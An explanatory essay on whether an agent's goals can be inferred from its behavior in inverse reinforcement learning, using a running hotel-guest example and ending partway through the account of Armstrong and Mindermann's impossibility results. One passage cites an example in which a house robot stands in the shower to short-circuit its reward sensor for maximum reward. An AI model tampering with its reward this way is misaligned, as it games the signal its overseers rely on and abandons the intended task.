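# Can an agent's goals be identified from its behavior? What the formal impossibility results show and what they are worth

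## What does it mean to say that a goal cannot be identified from behavior?

Identifying a goal from behavior means using what an agent does to work out what it wants. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Economists and psychologists have long studied this problem under the name of revealed preference, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) connects newer work in machine learning to that tradition. Researchers have formally defined goals and what it means to pursue them, and many of the results they have proved about the inference are negative. They show that the same behavior fits many goals, even when an observer has seen all of it. This inference seems easy in everyday life, as when we see somebody take milk out of the fridge and conclude that they wanted milk.

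Suppose a waiter offers a hotel guest tea or coffee every morning, and she always takes coffee. At least three explanations fit her choices. She may prefer coffee and pick what she likes (the coffee lover), she may prefer tea and always pick what she likes less (the contrarian), or she may take coffee out of habit, whatever she prefers (the creature of habit). Ten more years of breakfasts would not help the waiter tell these guests apart, because all three would take coffee every time.

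### The formal pieces

Most of the formal work describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The hotel example is a very small MDP. It has one state, breakfast with both pots on the table, and two actions, one for each pot. Whichever pot the guest chooses, the state is the same the next morning.

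A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every state, such as "choose coffee whenever both are on offer". When theorists assume that an observer fully knows an agent's behavior, they mean that the observer knows its policy. No record of past behavior could contain that much, because a policy also covers states that have never come up.

The reward function represents the goal. It assigns a number to each state, action or transition, and a fully rational agent acts to collect as much reward as it can over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For the coffee lover, the reward could be 1 for coffee and 0 for tea.

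In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use "planner" for whatever turns an agent's wants into actions. A planner is a map from reward functions to policies, so it contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. The coffee lover's planner picks the action with the highest reward, and the contrarian's picks the one with the lowest. The creature of habit's planner ignores the reward function and returns "coffee". A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy form a planner-reward pair.

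If the guest can only prefer coffee or prefer tea, and always does one or the other at breakfast, there are exactly four planners she could have:

| Planner | If she prefers coffee | If she prefers tea |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best | takes coffee | takes tea |
| Picks the worst | takes tea | takes coffee |
| Always coffee | takes coffee | takes coffee |
| Always tea | takes tea | takes tea |

That makes eight combinations of planner and preference. Seeing her take coffee rules out four of them. She prefers coffee in two of the remaining four and tea in the other two, so a waiter who began with equal confidence in all eight is as unsure of her preference as before. He has learned only which combinations are possible. For instance, if she prefers tea, she is not picking the drink she likes best.

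Regret measures the harm from a wrong guess. It is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would. Suppose the waiter stops asking and always brings coffee. If the guest prefers tea (with a reward of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee), she loses 1 every morning. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total loss is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the most that any policy could lose her.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. A waiter who has seen a customer order two breakfasts may need to see more to work out what the customer wants. But if he has seen every breakfast and still cannot tell whether the customer is a coffee lover or a contrarian, the customer's goal is not identifiable. Rawat and Rust, who survey both the economic and the machine-learning literature, ask whether one can invert the map from preferences and beliefs to a policy. This is impossible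 without further restrictions. Often the data do narrow the candidates to a set, in which case the goal is partially identifiable.

### A reward of zero explains everything

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs by trial and error, starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns high reward. This works well when someone can write down the reward function, as in chess, and less well when that is hard, as in scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behavior, usually that of someone who does the task well, and searches for a reward function that could explain it.

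Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem and immediately met the difficulty, even in the most favorable case, where the observer knows the whole policy and the agent is perfectly rational. They worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Given a reward for each state, a state's value is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The policy is optimal if and only if, in every state, the action it prescribes leads to next states whose average value is at least as high as for any other action. Each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the rewards, so a computer can search the solutions efficiently.

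A reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, because every state is then worth nothing, every comparison comes out as 0 ≥ 0, and every policy is optimal. A guest who cares about nothing loses nothing by taking coffee each morning, and would lose nothing by taking tea or tossing a coin. Ng and Russell added rules for choosing among the solutions, which favor the reward function that puts the most distance between the prescribed action and the next best one, and that keeps the rewards small and mostly zero. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains this approach in plain language. The rules are sensible, but they reflect a preference for certain kinds of explanation, and Ng and Russell called them heuristics. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives the all-zero reward as an example of why the problem is ill-posed.

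How much this matters depends on what the reward function is for. Rawat and Rust describe how engineers applied IRL to 110 million Google Maps trips, fitting a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters and improving the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. That improvement is useful even if nobody knows what drivers truly want. Skalse and Abate say that inferring an agent's true preferences is not fundamentally important for imitating it but is crucial for understanding its motives.

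### Ambiguity that more observation cures, and ambiguity that it does not

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) showed that the problem is more tractable for rational agents than it looks. They divided the ambiguity into two kinds, representational and experimental.

Representational ambiguity comes from the way the reward is written down. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every state's reward, doesn't change what an optimal agent does in any possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also count a constant reward, including zero, as representational ambiguity, because no experiment can exclude it. This is a little odd, since having no preferences is different from having the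 same preferences on another scale. Still, an agent with a constant reward has no regret whatever happens, so an observer who wrongly concludes that it wants coffee does it no harm. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to succeed only on agents that do have preferences.

Experimental ambiguity comes from observing the agent in too few environments. In their example, an agent in a grid with walls always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, but less, and the observer has never seen it give up x for y. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y instead of x when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, then it values y, and the observer has some idea how much. The waiter could run the same test by putting the coffee at the far end of the dining room.

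Amin and Singh give a procedure for an experimenter who can build any environment. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states through pairwise choices. Then, for every other state, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between staying there permanently and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. The odds at the switch show where that state falls between the worst and the best. One environment can test many states at once, and each round halves the remaining uncertainty, so for d states and a precision of ε the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε). A single environment can leave much more uncertainty. In their simulated mazes, where the top reward was 10, the best method they found that used only one maze was still off by more than 5 on some square.

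Amin and Singh's procedure assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that without this assumption there is a third kind of ambiguity, which comes from not knowing how rational the agent is, and that observing the agent in more environments may not remove it. For example, the contrarian gives tea a reward of 1 and coffee 0, and always takes the worst action under her own reward function. In any environment, the worst action under one reward function is the best action under its negative, so she always acts like a rational agent who prefers coffee. The procedure would therefore infer the reverse of her preferences, to high precision.

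A simple creature of habit is easier to detect. If she walks past a table laid with tea and out into the snow to find coffee, the waiter may start to suspect habit. But one can always write down a planner that stores a response for every environment and never uses the reward function. Such a planner can fit whatever the agent does, and it fits equally well with any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of pairing of planner and reward function degenerate, because it matches the policy perfectly but gives no useful information about what the agent wants.

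Nearly everyone would still guess that the guest loves coffee, and they would probably be right. But that guess depends on the belief that people mostly drink what they like, which no record of this guest's breakfasts can establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a belief a normative assumption.

### Noisy choosers and short descriptions

Working IRL methods need some assumption about rationality, and perfect rationality is a poor one for people, who make mistakes. A common substitute is the noisily rational agent, or Boltzmann agent, a model that *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces to work by Luce in 1959. Such an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value of an action is the discounted reward that it can expect after taking it. For the guest:

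P(coffee) = exp(β × value of coffee) / [exp(β × value of coffee) + exp(β × value of tea)]

The number β sets how rational she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches the perfect chooser. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the scale below zero, where the agent tends to choose what it likes less, and the contrarian is at minus infinity. The creature of habit is not on the scale, because her choices do not depend on value.

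Suppose now that the guest takes coffee on 88 mornings in 100 and tea on the rest. Under the Boltzmann model, β times the gap in value between coffee and tea must equal the natural logarithm of 88/12, which is about 2. Her choices determine only this product, so they fit a guest with β = 1 and a gap of 2 as well as a more careful chooser with β = 4 and a gap of 0.5. If β may be negative, they also fit a guest with β = −1 who prefers tea by 2. An observer therefore needs to know β to work out the gap, and at least the sign of β to tell which drink she prefers.

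The occasional tea may not be a mistake. Rawat and Rust show that economists reach the same formula by assuming that the agent always picks the best option but has passing reasons that the observer cannot see, such as a sore throat. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* criticizes the model because its probabilities depend only on the true value of each action, not on the effort of finding that value out. The model therefore cannot represent a guest who orders coffee because the tea list has forty entries and she has never read it. Armstrong and Mindermann object that human errors are often systematic, and a method that treats errors as random will interpret a repeated mistake as a preference.

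When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually take the simplest. A simplicity prior formalizes this habit by giving more initial credence to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The usual measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a chosen language, that outputs a description of the object. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of a simple string that can be described as "32 repetitions of '01'", whereas a random string of the same length, 64 characters, has no description much shorter than itself. If a hypothesis has a complexity of K bits, a natural prior gives it a weight of 2 to the power −K, so ten extra bits reduce its weight by a factor of about a thousand. Changing the language shifts all complexities by at most a constant, though this constant can be large. No program can compute K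 in general.

A simplicity prior does little to rule out contrarians, because "pick the worst" is hardly a longer instruction than "pick the best". Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not single out the intended pair of goal and decision rule.

They had human preferences in mind, but the same reasoning is relevant to trained AI models, whose developers would like to know what goals, if any, training has produced. Developers can do things to a model that an ordinary observer cannot do to a person, such as rerun it from the same starting point or examine its internals. This raises the question of whether, and how much, the impossibility results still limit what developers can learn about a model's goals. Another question is whether formal definitions of goals and rationality have taught researchers much beyond what behavior cannot reveal.

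## How much of the goal can be recovered if we know how rational the agent is?

Suppose the waiter learns from a reliable source that his guest is noisily rational, and also learns her β. He can then rule out that she is a contrarian or a creature of habit. He still cannot identify her reward function, because many reward functions would lead a noisily rational guest to behave in exactly the same way. But theorists can now describe those reward functions precisely, and for many purposes the differences between them do not matter.

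### Which differences leave a trace, and which ones matter

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data, in unlimited quantity, that an agent with that reward would produce. If f returns the same data for two reward functions, they belong to the same class, and no amount of such data can distinguish them. At best, a learning method can find the right class.

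An intended use of the reward function, such as computing the best policy, can also be written as a function, g, which groups together reward functions that are interchangeable for that use. The data are good enough for the use if any two reward functions that produce the same data, f(R1) = f(R2), also give the same result for the use, g(R1) = g(R2). For example, a guest who always picks her favorite drink shows the waiter only that she likes coffee better than tea, not how much better. He then knows enough to bring the right pot, but not enough to decide whether to walk to the next village for more coffee if it runs out.

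We can use the same test to compare data sources. One source is less ambiguous than another if it separates every pair of reward functions that the other separates, and more. Two sources are incomparable if each separates pairs that the other does not, and combining them then always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. If an object does not separate two reward functions, neither does anything computed from it. For example, if the waiter cannot recover the guest's reward function from a list of how much each action is worth to her, he cannot recover it from the choices that follow from that list.

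Besides perfect and Boltzmann-rational agents, Skalse and colleagues consider the maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) agent, which maximizes its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable, now and at every later step. Like a Boltzmann-rational agent, it chooses noisily, but it also puts some value on reaching states where it will have many options. They also consider comparisons, in which a person judges which of two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) is better. Companies often train AI systems on such judgments. The table gives their main results.

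| What the observer has, in unlimited quantity | What remains open |
|---|---|
| A perfectly rational policy that shows every best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| A Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards that the agent can never reach |
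| Noisy comparisons of fragments of trajectories | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments nearly everything except their order |

In this model, a judge who makes mistakes is more informative than one who makes none, because the judge errs more often when two trajectories are close in value. We can therefore infer from the error rate how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having enough data to measure every error rate.

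### Two guests with opposite feelings and the same behavior

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is the best-known way to change a reward function without changing behavior. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and then adjust the reward for going from s to s' by action a:

R2(s,a,s') = R1(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Let state A be the hotel lobby and state B the roof terrace, with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 10 and γ = 0.9 per hour. Moving from A to B gains 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Staying at B loses 1, because 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and moving from B to A loses 10. Staying at A changes nothing.

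Now take a guest, the sitter, who finds the stairs tiring but enjoys the terrace. Adding the adjustments to her rewards produces a very different character, the climber:

| | Sitter | Adjustment | Climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes up to the terrace | −4 | +9 | 5 |
| Stays on the terrace | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Comes down to the lobby | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Stays in the lobby | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The climber loves going up, feels nothing about the terrace and hates coming down. If she goes up and stays there, her total is 5. The sitter's total for the same plan is −4 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 5. If they go up and come straight back down, each gets −4, because the descent an hour later takes 9 off the climber's 5. Any plan that starts in the lobby is worth the same to both women, and any plan that starts on the terrace is worth exactly 10 less to the climber. So they always rank their options in the same way, and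 the best policy for both is to go up and stay up.

The adjustments cancel for any potential. Each step adds γΦ of the state the agent enters, and the next step subtracts the same amount, after discounting, when the agent leaves. Over an infinite path, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent cannot change. Shaping does not change the behavior of Boltzmann-rational agents either, because their choice probabilities depend only on differences between the values of actions in the same state.

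An observer learns even less from a perfectly rational guest. If the climb lowered the sitter's reward by 8 instead of 4, a perfectly rational sitter would still go up, since the terrace is worth 9 to her. A Boltzmann-rational sitter with β = 1 would choose the stairs over another hour in the lobby about 62 percent of the time if the climb lowered her reward by 4, and 52 percent if it lowered it by 8. The waiter can therefore infer from how often she stays in the lobby how much she minds the stairs compared with how much she likes the terrace.

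A waiter can predict where she will take her coffee without knowing whether she enjoys the sitting or the climbing. A hotel manager who is thinking of replacing the stairs with a lift needs to know which it is, because she would be grateful for the lift if she enjoys the sitting but would lose the only thing she enjoys if it is the climbing.

### An ambiguity that does harm

The other change that Boltzmann-rational and MCE behavior cannot rule out is S'-redistribution (S' stands for the next state). When an action has several possible outcomes, S'-redistribution is any change to their rewards that keeps the average the same.

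Suppose a breakfast menu offers toast, which is worth 1 to any guest, and a chef's surprise, which is equally likely to be porridge or kippers. One guest is indifferent to both dishes and values each at 0. Another loves porridge and detests kippers, and might value them at +10 and −10. The surprise is worth 0 on average to both guests, so they order it equally rarely. Then the kitchen runs out of kippers, and the surprise is always porridge from that day on. It is now worth 10 to the porridge lover and still 0 to the indifferent guest. If the waiter has concluded that the porridge lover is indifferent and keeps bringing her toast, she gets 1 each morning instead of 10.

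Skalse and colleagues proved that there is no limit to this kind of error. For any average rewards we choose, some reward function fits all the old behavior and gives the actions those averages wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. With two outcomes, the old behavior gives one equation for two unknown rewards, 0.5x + 0.5y = 0. If the chance of porridge changes to p, the new average, px + (1 − p)y, can be any number as long as p is not 0.5.

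Even a tiny change in the dynamics is enough, but the rewards must then be extreme. If the chance of porridge rises only from 50 to 51 percent, the surprise can be worth 10 only to somebody with rewards of +500 and −500. An observer who assumes that nobody has preferences that strong gets some protection, but this assumption is not part of the theorem.

The proof needs rewards that depend on the outcome, because if they depend only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute. But people care about outcomes, and the guest still has feelings about kippers even if the notation leaves them out. The waiter would do better to ask her which of the two dishes she prefers. This is a comparison of fragments, which is far less ambiguous than behavior according to the table, and her answer could quickly settle a question that years of watching her eat breakfast would not.

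### Watching the agent in a second environment

Economists have long had reason to want goals that carry over to new conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so the old rules don't reliably predict the effects of the change. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a tax on financial transactions. Predicting its impact requires knowing what investors want from trading, and even a perfect record of how they trade without the tax is not enough.

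Cao and colleagues study MCE agents whose rewards depend on the state and the action. They first show exactly how much one policy π leaves open. Pick any function v that gives a number to each state. Then there is exactly one reward function under which π is the agent's best policy and v(s) is the value of being in state s:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

The observer has to know λ, the weight of the bonus for unpredictability. The policy then fixes the first term but does not determine v. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. The hotel has two states with two actions in each, so there are four rewards to find. The policy supplies only one independent probability per state, which leaves two numbers free. With n states, n numbers are always free, one for the value of each state. The observer therefore cannot tell how much of an action's value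 to the agent is immediate reward and how much is what the agent hopes to get later.

A second environment can separate them. Suppose the observer sees two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors, or one agent under two sets of dynamics. The formula then gives two expressions for the same r(s,a), and setting them equal yields one linear equation for every state and action. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine v up to a constant, and so also the reward function up to a constant, which never affects behavior. Amin and Singh needed a series of specially designed environments and still left the reward's scale undetermined. Here two suitable environments are enough, and the known amount of noise fixes the scale.

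Suppose an impatient sitter discounts each hour by 0.5 instead of 0.9. The terrace is then worth only 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 to her, less than the 4 she loses by climbing, so she stays in the lobby. An impatient climber still gets her 5 at once, so she goes up. An observer who has seen both a patient and an impatient guest, and who knows that they share the same tastes, can therefore tell whether those tastes are the sitter's or the climber's.

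Rolland and colleagues turned "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can check. A certain matrix built from the two sets of dynamics and discount factors must have rank 2n − 1. They also proved that this condition is necessary. When only the discount factor varies, it reduces to a simpler condition on how differently the actions affect the next state, which the hotel satisfies. In practice the check can mislead, because small errors in the estimated dynamics can change the rank. Cao and colleagues point out that when two environments are nearly alike, the equations may have a unique solution but magnify every error in the estimated policies. For example, guests with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89 would satisfy the theorem's condition, but the waiter would learn very little from them.

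Some preferences stay hidden no matter how many environments we observe the agent in. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward function is never identifiable if the state includes something that evolves independently of the agent and of everything else, such as the weather. A guest may be much happier on sunny days, but the sun adds the same amount to her reward whatever she orders, so her orders cannot reveal it. This ambiguity matters only if someone could change the weather and wanted to use the inferred reward to decide whether to do so. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which data from two environments are enough to compute the best policy in a third, even though the reward function remains unknown.

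Sometimes one agent in one environment is enough. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim et al., 2021) considers MCE agents that act for a fixed number of steps. If each action's outcome is certain and the agent always starts in the same state, it follows each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(total reward). An observer can therefore calculate the difference in total reward between two trajectories from how often the agent follows each.

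We can get from totals to the rewards of single actions by solving linear equations, much as we could work out the price of each dish from a pile of restaurant bills. This works if the trajectories are varied enough. Extending this result, Cao and colleagues show that it works, for example, if the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, and the observer sees at least d + 1 steps. A guest who starts in the lobby can stay there or reach the terrace in one step, so observing two steps is enough, provided that the observer sees them often enough to estimate her probabilities.

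This is consistent with the example of the sitter and the climber, who behave identically in a world with certain outcomes, because Kim and colleagues' agents have a deadline and those two do not. In the last hour before checkout, the sitter has no reason to climb the stairs, since she will have no time to enjoy the terrace, but the climber still has good reason to. As the end approaches, future rewards count for less and immediate rewards show more clearly in behavior, much as they do in an impatient agent.

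But the observer has to know what the end is worth to the climber. If the climber knows that she must come down to check out, the last climb is worth 5 − 9 = −4 to her, the same as to the sitter, and the observer again cannot tell the two apart. The rewards must also stay the same over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the formula for a policy that varies over time. If the reward may vary too, the observer can again choose the value of every state freely, now separately for each step before the last, so the paper turns to prior assumptions about the structure of the reward.

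Recovering the goal also depends on whether the agent's actions affect outcomes. Kim and colleagues describe a world in which the next state is completely random, whatever the agent does. An agent that values one state 10 points above the rest behaves there just like an agent that values all states equally, because neither can influence which state comes next.

### When the model of rationality is wrong

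All of these results assume that the observer has the right model of how the agent's choices depend on its rewards, but nobody has such a model for people. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which errors in the model are harmless. Under its weaker standard, an error is harmless if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one. The stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true one, which is useful when nobody can find the best policy and the choice is among mediocre ones.

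By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model correctly identifies the best policies exactly when the agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. The agent's mistakes don't otherwise have to fit the model. For example, a guest might pick her favorite drink on 60 percent of mornings, however much she prefers it. An observer using the Boltzmann model would misjudge the strength of her preference but still bring the right pot. A systematic mistake, such as usually taking whichever pot is nearer, can break the condition and lead the observer to the wrong policies.

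By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust to only one kind of error, a wrong value of β, provided the true and assumed values are both positive. This error rescales the rewards without changing their order. The MCE model is likewise robust only to a wrong weight on unpredictability. The assumption of perfect rationality is not robust to any error, even by the weaker standard. If a guest takes coffee on 88 mornings and tea on 12, an observer who assumes that she never makes mistakes must conclude that she likes them equally.

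The guarantee fails for all three models if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, since researchers often pick the discount factor rather arbitrarily. The impatient sitter, for example, stays in the lobby because she discounts the future so heavily that the terrace is worth only 1 to her in total, and she would lose 4 by climbing the stairs. Suppose an observer knows that each hour on the terrace is worth 1 to her but assumes that her discount factor is 0.9. He calculates that the terrace is worth 9 to her in total, so he overlooks her impatience and wrongly concludes that she would lose at least 9 by climbing.

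It is harder to establish how large such errors are than that they exist. Skalse and Abate point out that their theorems require exactly the same best policies or exactly the same order, and they presume that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct result. How near it has to be depends on the case. In the hotel, the terrace is worth γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 at a discount factor of 0.9, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. An observer who assumes 0.95 when the truth is 0.9 will think a guest would put up with about twice as much to reach the terrace as the guest really would. Real people are even further from the model, since behavioral research suggests that they do not discount by a constant factor at all.

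Skalse and Abate also cite experimental evidence in their longer 2024 paper. They report that Chan and colleagues (2021) tried IRL with many models of human bias taken from psychology. Wrong models could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. They also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that being wrong about which options the agent had was sometimes catastrophic. A waiter would make this mistake if he inferred that a guest loved coffee when the guest had taken it without noticing the teapot. Chan and colleagues' result is more encouraging because it suggests that partial knowledge of human psychology is useful, though it gives no general rule for how much is enough.

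### Deciding without knowing which reward is true

Several reward functions may still fit after the observer has gathered all the available data. Most methods pick one and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that this choice is arbitrary and leaves the observer unaware of how bad the result could be. They propose keeping all the candidates and making the decision whose worst result across them is least bad. The size of that worst result measures how uninformative the data are for that decision, which makes the yes-or-no test of Skalse and colleagues a matter of degree.

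A small simulation illustrates the method. An agent called Alice travels along a three-lane road and values the objects on it: a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner is not given these values. From one demonstration and five comparisons, it has to estimate how much more Alice likes a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The candidates that fit the feedback give differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner answers with the midpoint, 0.20, which is guaranteed to be within 0.82 of the true difference. If it had picked a candidate arbitrarily, it could have been off by as much as 1.64.

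Halving the worst error is useful, but the range runs from well below zero to well above it, so after six pieces of feedback the learner still cannot determine which policy Alice prefers. It does have an accurate measure of its uncertainty, which gives it a reason to ask her more questions before doing anything drastic.

The guarantee also depends on which reward functions count as candidates. Lazzati and Metelli allow only rewards between 0 and 1. Without some such limit, examples like the kippers would have no worst case, because the rewards could be arbitrarily extreme. The candidates must also include the true reward function, which again requires an assumption about rationality. Lazzati and Metelli's method can work with the fairly weak assumption that the agent's behavior falls short of the best possible by at most some amount t. This is easier to defend than an exact model of the agent's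 mistakes. But the contrarian falls as far short as she can, so the observer can include her true preferences only by making t so large that her behavior rules out almost nothing.

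## What did Armstrong and Mindermann prove about agents whose rationality is unknown?

Nearly all methods for recovering goals need a model of how the agent turns what it wants into what it does. In a 2018 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without one. Their observer knows the agent's whole policy and how its environment works, but not how rational the agent is. The observer has to split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) is that policy.

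Armstrong and Mindermann prove outright that every reward function fits the policy. They also prove that some useless explanations of the policy are about as short as any explanation can be, but only for programming languages that meet a certain condition. They conjecture that the explanation most people would consider right is longer than the useless ones.

### Every goal fits

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP) without its reward function. A candidate reward function gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and a policy prescribes one action in each state. A policy can still depend on the past, because the description of a state may include everything that has happened so far. For example, an agent may behave differently on its fortieth morning than on its first. The observer knows the whole policy, so any remaining ambiguity cannot come from a shortage of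 data.

Theorem 1 has two parts. First, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns the reward function into the policy. Second, for any planner that can produce the policy, there is a reward function that the planner turns into that policy.

The first part holds because one possible planner returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. The second part follows from the definition of "can produce". Armstrong and Mindermann call the first proof trivial and the second even more trivial.

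Behavior therefore does not restrict the reward function. It rules out only planners that could not have produced that behavior under any reward, such as one that always chooses tea when the guest in fact takes coffee.

The proof is trivial. The result can still be important, but it depends on allowing every possible map from reward functions to policies, including maps that no sensible person would use to describe a human. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that an observer should exclude most of these maps, but the observer needs a normative assumption to do so.

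Armstrong and Mindermann also express this in terms of probability. To work out how strongly a policy supports a reward function, the observer needs to know how likely an agent with that reward function is to follow the policy. This likelihood is an average over planners, so it is undefined until the observer assigns each planner a probability.

Suppose the waiter believes that 90 percent of guests pick what they like best, 2 percent pick what they like least, 4 percent always take coffee and 4 percent always take tea, whichever drink they prefer. A guest who prefers coffee takes it with probability 0.94, and one who prefers tea takes coffee with probability 0.06. If he initially thought both preferences equally likely, he should be 94 percent confident that a guest who takes coffee prefers it. If he swaps the first two numbers, so that 90 percent of guests pick what they like least, he should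 be 94 percent confident that she prefers tea. He can't settle which numbers are right by watching other guests, because the same problem arises with each of them.

### What a wrong guess could cost

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem about faulty rewards to measure the harm this ignorance can do. The theorem comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), in which a learning program receives reward readings that may be wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

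Everitt and colleagues describe such faults with a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into a reading. If any corruption function is possible, the robot cannot work out what to do, because the high reading it gets in the shower and the reading it gets for baking cakes could each be false. In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the planner is likewise an unknown distortion between the true reward and what the observer sees, but the observer sees behavior instead of a reading.

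According to the theorem, if the distortion could be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the greatest regret any policy could have.

Suppose one drink is worth +1 to the guest and the other −1, but the waiter doesn't know which is which. If he always brings coffee and she prefers tea, she gets −1 every morning instead of +1, a regret of 2 per day, which is the worst possible result. If he flips a coin every morning, she gets 0 on average, so her regret is 1 per day whichever drink she prefers.

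He cannot do better than flipping the coin. If he brings coffee on a fraction q of mornings, her average daily regret is 2(1 − q) if she prefers coffee and 2q if she prefers tea. The two add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more.

The general proof works in the same way. It pairs each reward function with its opposite, which is −R if rewards run from −1 to 1, and 1 − R if they run from 0 to 1, as in Everitt and colleagues' version. A policy loses under one reward function whatever it gains under the other, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other. A policy's regret under the first plus its regret under the second therefore equals the gap between the best and the worst policy. For the pair with the widest gap, one of the two regrets must be at least half of that gap.

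In their introduction, Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as near-maximal, which is a stronger claim than half. This applies to a waiter who settles on one reward function and serves its best policy, because he does as badly as possible if the true reward function is the opposite. A waiter who hedges can lower the regret he risks to half, but no further, and only if he tosses a coin or otherwise varies the drink from day to day.

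The theorem is about the worst case, however improbable that case is. It applies equally to a waiter who has never seen the guest and to one who has watched her take coffee for ten years. By this standard, both should flip a coin, even though the second waiter has good reason to expect her to take coffee again.

Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because if the true reward could be distorted in any way, the readings would have no connection to it. They take it as a reason to specify which faults are possible. Armstrong and Mindermann also find the regret bound unsurprising. Researchers usually get around such "no free lunch" theorems by assuming that simple hypotheses are more probable. The more original part of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is the argument that this assumption doesn't work for goals.

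### Five accounts of one guest

Suppose a guest's behavior is slightly more complex. She drinks coffee at breakfast, and she takes her umbrella when it rains unless she has lingered over a second cup. Almost anyone would say that she likes coffee, prefers to stay dry, and forgets things when she is late. This explanation is the intended planner-reward pair. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs that fit her behavior just as well.

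The indifferent planner returns the observed policy for any reward function. Paired with a reward of zero everywhere, it describes a guest who wants nothing but still acts as observed.

The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. It fits her behavior if the reward function gives 1 to whatever she does in each state and 0 to everything else. On this account she never makes a mistake, and she wants to get wet when she walks into the rain after her second cup.

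The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. It is paired with a reward function that gives −1 to whatever the guest does and 0 to everything else. Under this interpretation, she dislikes everything she does and would prefer any alternative.

There is also a more general construction, which reverses the sign of a pair. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what p would do, so −p(R) = p(−R). If it receives −R, the two minus signs cancel:

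(−p)(−R) = p(R)

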